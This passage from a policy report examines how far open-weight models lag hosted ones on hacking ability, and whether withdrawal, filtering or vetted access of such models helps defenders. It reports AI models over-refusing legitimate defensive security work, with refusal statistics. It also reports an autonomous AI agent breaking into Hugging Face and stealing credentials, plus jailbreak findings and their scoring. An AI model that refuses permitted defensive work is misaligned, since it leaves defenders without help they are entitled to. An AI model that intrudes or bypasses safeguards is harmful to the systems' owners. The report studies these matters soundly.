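AISI noted that its simulated networks had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It treated the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it had fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also said that it hadn't tuned its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly.

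AISI's most important warning was that its result could not be used to predict whether future open-weight models would repeat a recent jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. The open-weight models in the July comparison matched hosted models from before that jump. Their four-month lag behind February's models was no reason to expect open-weight models to match April's models in August.

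If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, the December test shows that an open-weight model reached the Preview's level on network attacks within about seven months. That was near the top of July's range, but nobody could have known in July how long it would take. Nobody knows now when open-weight models will reach GPT-6 Astra's level either, although Faisal reports that AISI expects them to match the best abilities of today's hosted models during 2027.

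### One model, several lags

The length of the lag also depends on what testers count. Moonshot released its earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, and AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with the strongest American models on The Last Ones and on 41 tasks that involve writing exploits for real browser flaws.

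| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 | about 0.15 |
| Exploits that could run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |

In the illustrative model of access withdrawal, these results would put Kimi K3's quality as a substitute, s, between 0 and 0.6. An attacker who gets halfway into a network may gain nothing, so the number of complete attacks is probably a better guide to harm than the average step reached. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time, unless early failures alerted someone.

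The lag was short when measured by first success. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it less than four months later. The exploit results showed a larger gap, though they come from one benchmark. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but produced no verified solutions on the hardest set of problems.

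The research group Epoch AI combines many security tests into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that score to estimate how far open-weight models lagged in October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model at the time, 160 points. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, GPT-5.5 scored 162, and Mythos Preview scored 165, while the best hosted models had already reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

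The lag can be shorter for general ability. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days behind the best public models when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. A withdrawal therefore gains less time just before such a release than just after it. Raschka's figures are not directly comparable with the 148 days for network attacks, because he counted only models open to the public, which excludes Mythos 5.

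### The model and the software around it

These comparisons treat ability as a property of the model, but a model usually works inside other software, called a harness, that gives it instructions, runs its code and checks its answers. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the danger comes from the whole system, so a rule that restricts only the model misses part of the danger.

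Researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a very small open-weight model that runs on a laptop. With conventional analysis tools and test inputs that the researchers had prepared by hand, the system found all nine in about four minutes. Without the handmade parts, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to two of the nine faulty lines.

The score of 9 out of 9 doesn't show that a tiny model can replace a leading one. The team had refined the system on these same nine flaws through five versions, and conventional techniques accounted for seven of the finds. The only find that the team credited to the model's own reading of the code duplicated one from another part of the system. A single score for a whole system can make the model look responsible for work that other software did.

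The 0 of 9 result is also limited evidence, because the model was far smaller than the ones AISI tested and Riegler and colleagues didn't check whether a larger model would need less help.

Another of their experiments tested jailbreaks, the kind of finding that led to the June order. They made 225 automated attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models. An AI judge rated 40 per cent of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 61 per cent of attempts as successful and the researcher 46 per cent. A government that acted on the judge's ratings could withdraw a model that gave attackers no usable harmful content. The exact percentages depend on one person's reading, though three automated graders also rated GPT-4o as the more harmful model.

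Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting access to models is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should say how much of a result comes from the model. Critics can use the same numbers to make a stronger case for restriction. If a small model finds nothing without a harness built by an expert, then taking away the best models leaves the typical attacker with nothing useful. Riegler and colleagues accept this for typical attackers but reply that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build a harness, and that anyone can use one once its maker publishes it.

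They also grant that restrictions gain time, but think it is less than supporters suppose. By 30 April, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of its expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that withdrawing one company's model achieves little if a rival's remains available. It is weaker evidence against restriction in general, because GPT-5.5 is also a hosted model that its provider can restrict.

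A better harness could make the effective lag shorter than AISI's figures. In a separate study that Riegler and colleagues cite, the same model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of a set of tasks, depending on the harness. A provider's tests therefore show only the minimum that a model can do. Riegler and colleagues concede that this is the best argument for restricting access to the model.

### What a few months are worth

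Some writers doubt that a delay of this length matters. In June, Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026) and urged governments to strengthen defences for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5. Less than five months later, people could download one, at least for network attacks, which supports his forecast. But strengthening defences takes time, so his preferred policy also benefits from a delay.

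The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and little had visibly changed. GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. After a wave of serious flaws became known in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

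The value of an adaptation buffer depends on how much defenders repair before it ends. Suppose that a restricted model can find a fixed stock of flaws, that defenders repair a share r of the remaining flaws each month, and that attackers get an equally good model after T months. The share of flaws still open at that point is

Exposure remaining = (1 − r)^T

If defenders repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month and the substitute arrives in five months, 33 per cent of the flaws (0.8^5) will remain when it arrives. The table shows the result for different repair rates and waiting times. The waiting times come from AISI's measurements, but the repair rates are invented.

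| Repaired each month | After 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% | 59% | 48% | 35% |
| 20% | 41% | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| 30% | 24% | 17% | 8% | 3% |

To halve their exposure in five months, defenders would have to repair about 13 per cent of the remaining flaws every month. Faster repair can reduce exposure more than a longer buffer. If defenders repair 5 per cent a month, doubling the buffer from five months to ten reduces exposure from 77 to 60 per cent, while keeping the five-month buffer and raising the repair rate to 20 per cent reduces it to 33 per cent.

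The formula is optimistic, partly because it ignores the new flaws that programmers keep adding. If they added five a month to an original stock of 100, then at a repair rate of 20 per cent about 50 flaws would remain after five months instead of 33. Patches also protect only the users who install them. If defenders had patches for 67 per cent of the flaws but a fifth of users hadn't installed them, average exposure would be about 46 per cent.

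Attackers can exploit that last delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from published fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. But if defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first, the likely harm will fall faster than the share of flaws still open.

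The formula also shows how many more flaws stay open when defenders lose the tool. If vetted access lets them repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws a month, and a complete withdrawal cuts this to 10 per cent, then 59 per cent are still open after five months instead of 33. To bring that down to 33 per cent, the withdrawal would have to hold off the substitute for about ten and a half months. The June order took Mythos 5 away from its American users for 14 days, almost a tenth of the 148-day buffer before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, though they could still use older models.

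Withdrawing access to a hosted model could lengthen the buffer if open-weight developers train on its answers, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing. In this example, the withdrawal would have to more than double the buffer.

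## What defenders report losing and what restores it

No published study appears to measure how much more slowly defenders fix flaws after they lose access to a model. Their losses are easier to see in individual incidents, in tests of how often models refuse security work, and in what defenders found while they had it.

### An intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that reached some internal datasets and stole several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

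The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders needed to know the order of events, which credentials the agent had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first sent the log to leading hosted models, but it was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

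The disclosure doesn't name the hosted models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, it didn't help that Anthropic passes Fable's blocked requests to an Opus model, because Opus had filters too. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, those filters blocked work such as exploiting flaws unless the user had approval.

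On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion came from its own test of several models' hacking ability, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The case shows how safeguards can hinder a defender, but it isn't an example of a criminal evading a restriction.

Some of the best-known reactions came before that disclosure. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). That is still a fair description of what happened to the responders. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails". That may be true in general, but a test run by the models' own developer is not evidence for it.

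Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them. His company's written statement was more careful, saying that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials and the attacker's data on the defenders' own systems.

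Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost before it switched. The loss was probably small, because it had suitable computers, a good substitute and staff who work with open-weight models every day, none of which a town council's IT office has. One reader asked under the disclosure whether a much smaller model would do for organisations without such hardware, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on fairly affordable machines. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the disclosure doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail incident responders.

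### Researchers' complaints and the OpenCode breach

Security researchers began complaining the day after Fable 5's release. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker model. He thought the filter reacted to any security-related vocabulary.

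Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is compatible with Suiche's experience, because the average includes people who draft letters or build websites, while a researcher who works on software flaws all day could trigger the safeguards in most sessions.

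By July the complaints had spread. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarises a second TechCrunch report that the limits were hindering both network defenders and researchers who attack systems to find flaws. In August Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes how each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, which wastes time that is scarce during a live incident. Cisco sells security products, so Talos has an interest in the argument, but Hugging Face's account supports it.

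Outside observers disagreed about the remedy. In a Reuters report by Soni and Singh on 22 July, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards had given Chinese companies an opening. He wanted American providers to vary access by user and warned against simply removing protection.

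A breach in October is weaker evidence about refusals. On 17 October OpenCode, an open-source AI coding tool, announced that intruders had broken into an older system. OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack" and said it affected 1.4 per cent of users of its online Console, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). Some of those users had stored API keys there, which are passwords that let software use a hosted model at the owner's expense.

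Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, writes that the response exposed how companies without vetted access to less restricted models increasingly struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. Neither account describes a request that a model refused, or how much a refusal delayed the response. Hugging Face reported what kind of material the providers blocked and which model it used instead.

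The breach is a possible example of regional bans harming law-abiding customers. Bot Mutiny notes that stolen keys can help people in countries without access to American models collect the huge number of answers that distillation needs. If the thieves wanted the keys for that, OpenCode's users paid for someone else to evade a ban. Some reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and a few of more than $1,000. Users then lost access for a time because Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed had been stolen. But sceptics replied that nobody had shown any link to distillation, and OpenCode had not explained how it knew of one.

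### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of refusals, analysed how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 single requests for help. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of them, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent.

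A program counted the refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm unable to". To check it, three of the researchers read 200 of the answers. Their agreement figures imply that they confirmed 65 of the 100 answers the program had marked as refusals and found five refusals among the 100 it had not marked. The last column of the table corrects the published results using these two error rates. The correction is rough because the rates may differ between tasks.

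| Type of request | Refused, as published | Refused, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% | about 31% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | about 26% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | about 19% |
| Incident response | 18.9% | about 16% |
| Log analysis | 0% | about 5% |
| All requests | 12.2% | about 12% |

The overall refusal rate isn't necessarily an upper bound, though Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds because the program found more refusals than people did. Refusals were much rarer among the 2,390 answers than among the 200, so the refusals the program missed roughly cancel its false alarms. Correcting for both errors lowers the highest rates but doesn't change the order of the tasks.

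Log analysis had the lowest rate in the study, yet hosted models blocked it for Hugging Face. Hugging Face's log contained working attack code, which probably explains the difference, so the name of a task is a poor guide to whether a filter will block it.

Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students truthfully mentioned the competition, their defending team or some other authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so the statements seem to have caused some of the refusals. The models' developers had a reason to distrust such claims, because attackers make them too, as the Chinese group that misused Claude in 2025 did when it posed as a security company.

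Some refusals in the study may have been justified. One student wanted to train a team with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The purpose was legitimate, but a provider could reasonably decline to supply such a tool to someone whose story it can't check.

The study also casts some doubt on Suiche's theory about vocabulary. The models refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as others. But the team predicted refusals better from a request's overall meaning than from attack-related words and claims of authorisation combined. The first method scored 0.83 and the second 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Fable 5's filter may work differently from those older models.

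Other studies found higher and lower refusal rates. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of five runs. The leading models it tested also covered just 4 to 8 per cent of the known flaws and raised many false alarms. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in 400 penetration-testing runs across four models when the work was presented as legitimate. Models with safeguards can therefore refuse a student who has a real reason and still help anyone who tells a plausible story.

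*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging requests by their technical content instead of the user's stated intent. It uses five criteria: how much the request would contribute to an attack, how risky it is, how complex it is, how much it would help defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would make decisions more consistent, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who sends the same request. All of these studies predate Fable 5.

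### What defenders find, and how much they repair

Mozilla's work on its web browser, Firefox, shows the clearest gain for defenders. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148.

The difference between those totals may not come from the models alone, because Mozilla may have searched more code the second time or spent more on the search. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and budget. If the models did account for the whole difference, Opus 4.6 would be a very poor substitute. Its s would be about 0.08, compared with the 0.8 that the illustrative model uses for defenders, and defenders would lose far more than in that illustration if the better model were withdrawn.

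Other reports describe gains in speed and depth. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tested Mythos on live code from critical parts of its infrastructure. The model could combine several lesser flaws and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) quotes Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the security company SpecterOps, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of intermittent attempts. Because OpenAI chose the testimonial, it shows that such gains are possible but doesn't establish that they are typical.

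Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

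If the average report had waited a month, these totals would imply a repair rate of around 4 per cent a month. The actual rate is uncertain, because some reports may have been only days old and some maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as open. At 4 per cent, most flaws would still be open when a substitute arrived after five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download in the same month as VulnCheck's count, when many of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found were probably still open.

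Mozilla did much better, most likely because the team that searched for the flaws could also fix them. Elsewhere, the reports go to maintainers who didn't ask for them and may be volunteers. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder greater control of a computer. In August it was still working with partners to get them fixed.

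If maintainers already have thousands of reports to deal with, losing a flaw-finding model for two weeks delays few repairs, which weakens one argument against withdrawal. The loss is greater for teams that use the model to write and test patches or to investigate a break-in, because it speeds up the slowest part of the work.

### Narrower filters

Providers can restore some of what defenders have lost by making their filters more precise. Anthropic has gone furthest with this in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company had concluded that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

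Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its filter learns from, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Patients can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, students can ask about coursework, and doctors get more help with clinical tasks.

Professional researchers gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded in August that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine developer's request can look like an attacker's, just as a test of a patch can look like an attack. The 85 per cent figure counts requests, and those still blocked include requests from scientists who develop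 treatments.

Something similar happened in security. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* predicted about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session for users of its programming tool, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code. The filters still redirect requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws. A hospital that buys its software usually has only the compiled program, so it gains less from this change than the company that wrote the code.

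### Getting approved

Some defensive work looks so much like an attack that no filter would allow it, so defenders need vetted access to do it. OpenAI offers this access through Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic offers it through its Cyber Verification Program. The table lists the levels of access under each program's current rules.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
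|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Security assessments, advanced research on flaws | None published |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
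| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None |

Approval for the lower levels isn't especially hard to get. Anthropic asks individuals for photo identification, a description of their security work and a paid account, and it invites volunteer maintainers and independent researchers to apply. One researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning had approval that afternoon, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

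However, the lower levels don't always unlock much. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits and getting past login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, so Blue restored almost nothing for a researcher who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Two specialised models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 57.3 per cent and 95.0 per cent respectively under Daybreak Red. The test probably understates Blue's value to a typical defender, because Blue is meant for less aggressive work, for which OpenAI gave no comparable figure.

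That researcher can't apply for Red as an individual. Blue also leaves standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so independent defenders get fewer refusals only on older models. Anthropic is more generous in that its lowest level includes Claude Mythos 5.2, but individuals can't apply for the levels that allow penetration testing and writing exploits.

Small testing firms can reach Anthropic's middle level, but they need more paperwork than established ones. A firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year, and it needs two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Every applicant at that level must have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A large bank probably has all of this already, but a new three-person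 firm would have to put it in place.

Access also depends on how people buy the model. Anthropic's programme excludes free accounts, and most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock have to wait for a new data storage system. A user with an individual plan for the coding tool Cursor learned in a support forum thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, that only enterprise teams could join through Cursor.

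In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, which is too slow for an emergency. Hugging Face needed its log analysed within hours, and OpenAI added it to its own programme only after the intrusion. Defenders therefore have to apply before they need access, which favours organisations that employ someone to plan for incidents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to consider possible refusals when choosing their investigation tools.

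Refusals can continue after approval. In an approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic warns that legitimate work may still be blocked and lists activities that stay blocked for everyone, including work on command-and-control servers. Hugging Face's log contained traces of such servers. Examining those traces is different from building a server, but a filter has to distinguish the two, so approval might not have stopped the refusals.

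Providers also make mistakes when vetting people. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would be approved. At that time, applicants who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days, and admitted in July that it expected to turn down some eligible people by mistake.

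An approved account is more valuable to thieves because anyone who takes it over also gets the reduced safeguards. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic's lowest level of access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow API keys at all. Volunteer maintainers will have to handle that change alone, without the security staff a bank can assign to it.

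## Choosing between release, vetted access and withdrawal

A developer or government deciding who may use a capable model can work through five questions. The questions are ordered so that an early answer can make the rest unnecessary.

### Five questions, in order

1. Is the capability available elsewhere, and if not, for how long will it stay that way? Testers can give the model and its nearest rivals, including open-weight ones, the same tasks and tools. If a model that anyone can download does equally well, withdrawal denies attackers almost nothing.
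2. Which attackers depend on this model? Many novices get by with ready-made scripts, and state agencies can build their own tools. The people most likely to need the model are persistent attackers who can direct an AI agent but couldn't do the work themselves.
3. Which defenders would lose it, and what would they use? A team with thousands of unrepaired flaws can manage for a while without a tool that finds more. A team that is investigating a break-in can't wait, and a small one may have no substitute ready.
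4. Can the restriction be narrower than a full withdrawal? A provider can close individual accounts, filter one kind of request, or admit only vetted users.
5. What would show that the restriction should end? Whoever imposes it should name a date, a test result or a repair in advance.

A provider can run tests to answer the first question and consult customer records for the third, but its answer about attackers will be less certain because its records include only those it caught. The less it knows about attackers, the more reason it has to choose a narrow restriction, which does less damage if its guess about them is wrong.

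### What developers and officials chose in 2026

| Choice | Case | Who could use the model | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted release first | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners at first | Nine weeks, until a filtered model of the same class went on general release |
| Limited release at government request | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | 13 days |
| General release with strong filters | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone in a supported region | Since 9 June, apart from the suspension |
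| Full withdrawal | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | 18 days for Fable 5, 14 for Mythos 5's first returning US users |

The argument for vetted release is that defenders need time to repair software. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that programmers and then administrators have to test each patch, because a faulty update can cause serious disruption. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought airports to a halt in 2024. Giving defenders access first lets them do this work before attackers have the same tool for finding vulnerabilities. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that everyone else then waits longer for the model's benefits, and that outsiders can't check the developer's claims about it. Without testing the model, outsiders also can't judge whether the restriction is necessary.

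Before GPT-5.6 launched, officials asked OpenAI to limit its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company and traces it to the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria for approval were unclear. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

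Unlike the June withdrawal, this limit didn't take away anything people already relied on, and defenders still had GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that the company wanted to use the preview to learn whether its filters interrupted legitimate work. But 20 selected companies are unlikely to send the same requests as a town council's IT office, so such a preview could miss the interruptions that ordinary defenders face.

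It is hard to say whether the 13 days protected anyone. In OpenAI's tests, the model found bugs in two browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not on its own turn them into a complete working attack. Axios reported on the government's extra testing but mentioned no finding that changed the launch.

Fable 5's general release gave the public most of a powerful model's abilities but filtered the riskiest. The filters also covered distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first passed distillation requests to a weaker model without telling the user. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days of the launch. Its mistake matters for other restrictions too, because a defender who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered may trust a poor result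 and has no reason to look for a better tool.

The government ended the full withdrawal on terms that barely addressed attackers' other options. Under the terms listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic would detect and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. Customers therefore still don't know what kind of finding would make them lose access to the model again.

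### Three approaches to favouring defenders

A year before Glasswing, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to decide who should get access. Under "differential access", developers shape access to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The paper described three approaches for rising levels of risk.

Under Promote Access, the developer makes a lower-risk capability widely available, perhaps with open weights, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt it. Manage Access divides users into tiers. For example, major software and security companies might get nearly the full model, while start-ups and independent researchers could use it to write a proof of concept but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary filtered version. Deny by Default restricts the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give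 a criminal group the powers of a state, to a few closely monitored defenders.

To choose among these options, a developer rates the model's security skills from zero (none) to six (those of a well-resourced state). It also rates defenders by how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them. If a model scores differently in different areas, the developer uses the highest score. This is cautious, but it can lead to needlessly broad restrictions. A model that scores five at writing exploits and two at analysing malware would count as a five, although a filter on exploits alone might let malware analysts keep their access. Under the paper's scheme, however, developers can lower a model's rating by adding safeguards of this kind.

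Deny by Default, the approach that the paper reserves for the most dangerous models, normally leaves some defenders with access. The June order was harsher because it took Mythos 5 from every approved partner for two weeks. The paper warns that such restrictions can create an "offensive overhang", in which defenders lack a capability that hostile states are building or stealing.

### A capability that no other model has

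In early December 2026, the ability of two OpenAI models to break into AISI's Zero Energy network came close to this category. For a capability like this, the evidence favours giving vetted defenders the full version first, then releasing a filtered version to everyone else after outside testers have tried to break the filters.

The case for vetted release over full withdrawal is fairly strong, because defenders can use their lead over attackers, provided nobody steals the model or takes over an approved account. It is much less certain whether the public should get a filtered version at once or wait. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable because of Fable's filters, which suggests that strong filters can protect a model in general use, but nobody has shown that they would hold for months against a state agency.

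The right length for the vetted phase depends on how fast its members fix the flaws they find. If they fix them as slowly as VulnCheck's count might imply, the developer would gain more by paying for patches than by extending the restriction.

A restriction on help with biological weapons may need to last longer than one on help with finding software flaws, because a new vaccine takes years to develop and distribute, and the pathogen can still harm people who haven't had it.

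### A capability that open-weight models already match

Withdrawal helps least when attackers can download a substitute. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests promoting access in this situation and monitoring for misuse. Officials also have few ways to restrict the substitute. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that once a model's weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

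Deciding what counts as a match is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Mythos 5 on simulated company networks, but those tests didn't measure how well Kimi finds flaws in a browser's source code. A provider could therefore stop restricting the matched ability and keep its filters on the others.

Some filtering is worth keeping even after a true match, at least for plainly criminal steps such as stealing passwords, because a fast hosted model with no filters would still help criminals who struggle to run their own. We can be confident that full withdrawal would achieve very little in this situation, but exactly how far a provider should relax its filters is less clear.

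### A new weakness in a deployed model's safeguards

After the June dispute, Anthropic divided jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor one gets through only the filter's safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. A narrow harmful one makes the model help with one specific kind of harmful request, and a universal one with a whole class of them. Anthropic is also drafting a way to score each jailbreak with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

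- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

The jailbreak behind the June order would score low on capability gain, because much weaker models could reproduce its results. It would probably score low on breadth too, since the reported cases involved finding flaws and one proof of concept. Outsiders can't score it on the other two criteria without more detail about the technique.

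For a weakness like that one, the evidence favours keeping the model in use while the provider repairs the filter. If the repair takes time, the provider can temporarily block the whole category of request or watch the relevant accounts more closely. Suspending general access at once would be justified if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak that exposed a unique capability.

Even then, vetted defenders could usually keep their access, because a jailbreak helps people get past filters and approved users of a less filtered model have little need of one. The reported jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards, but the June order also covered Mythos 5.

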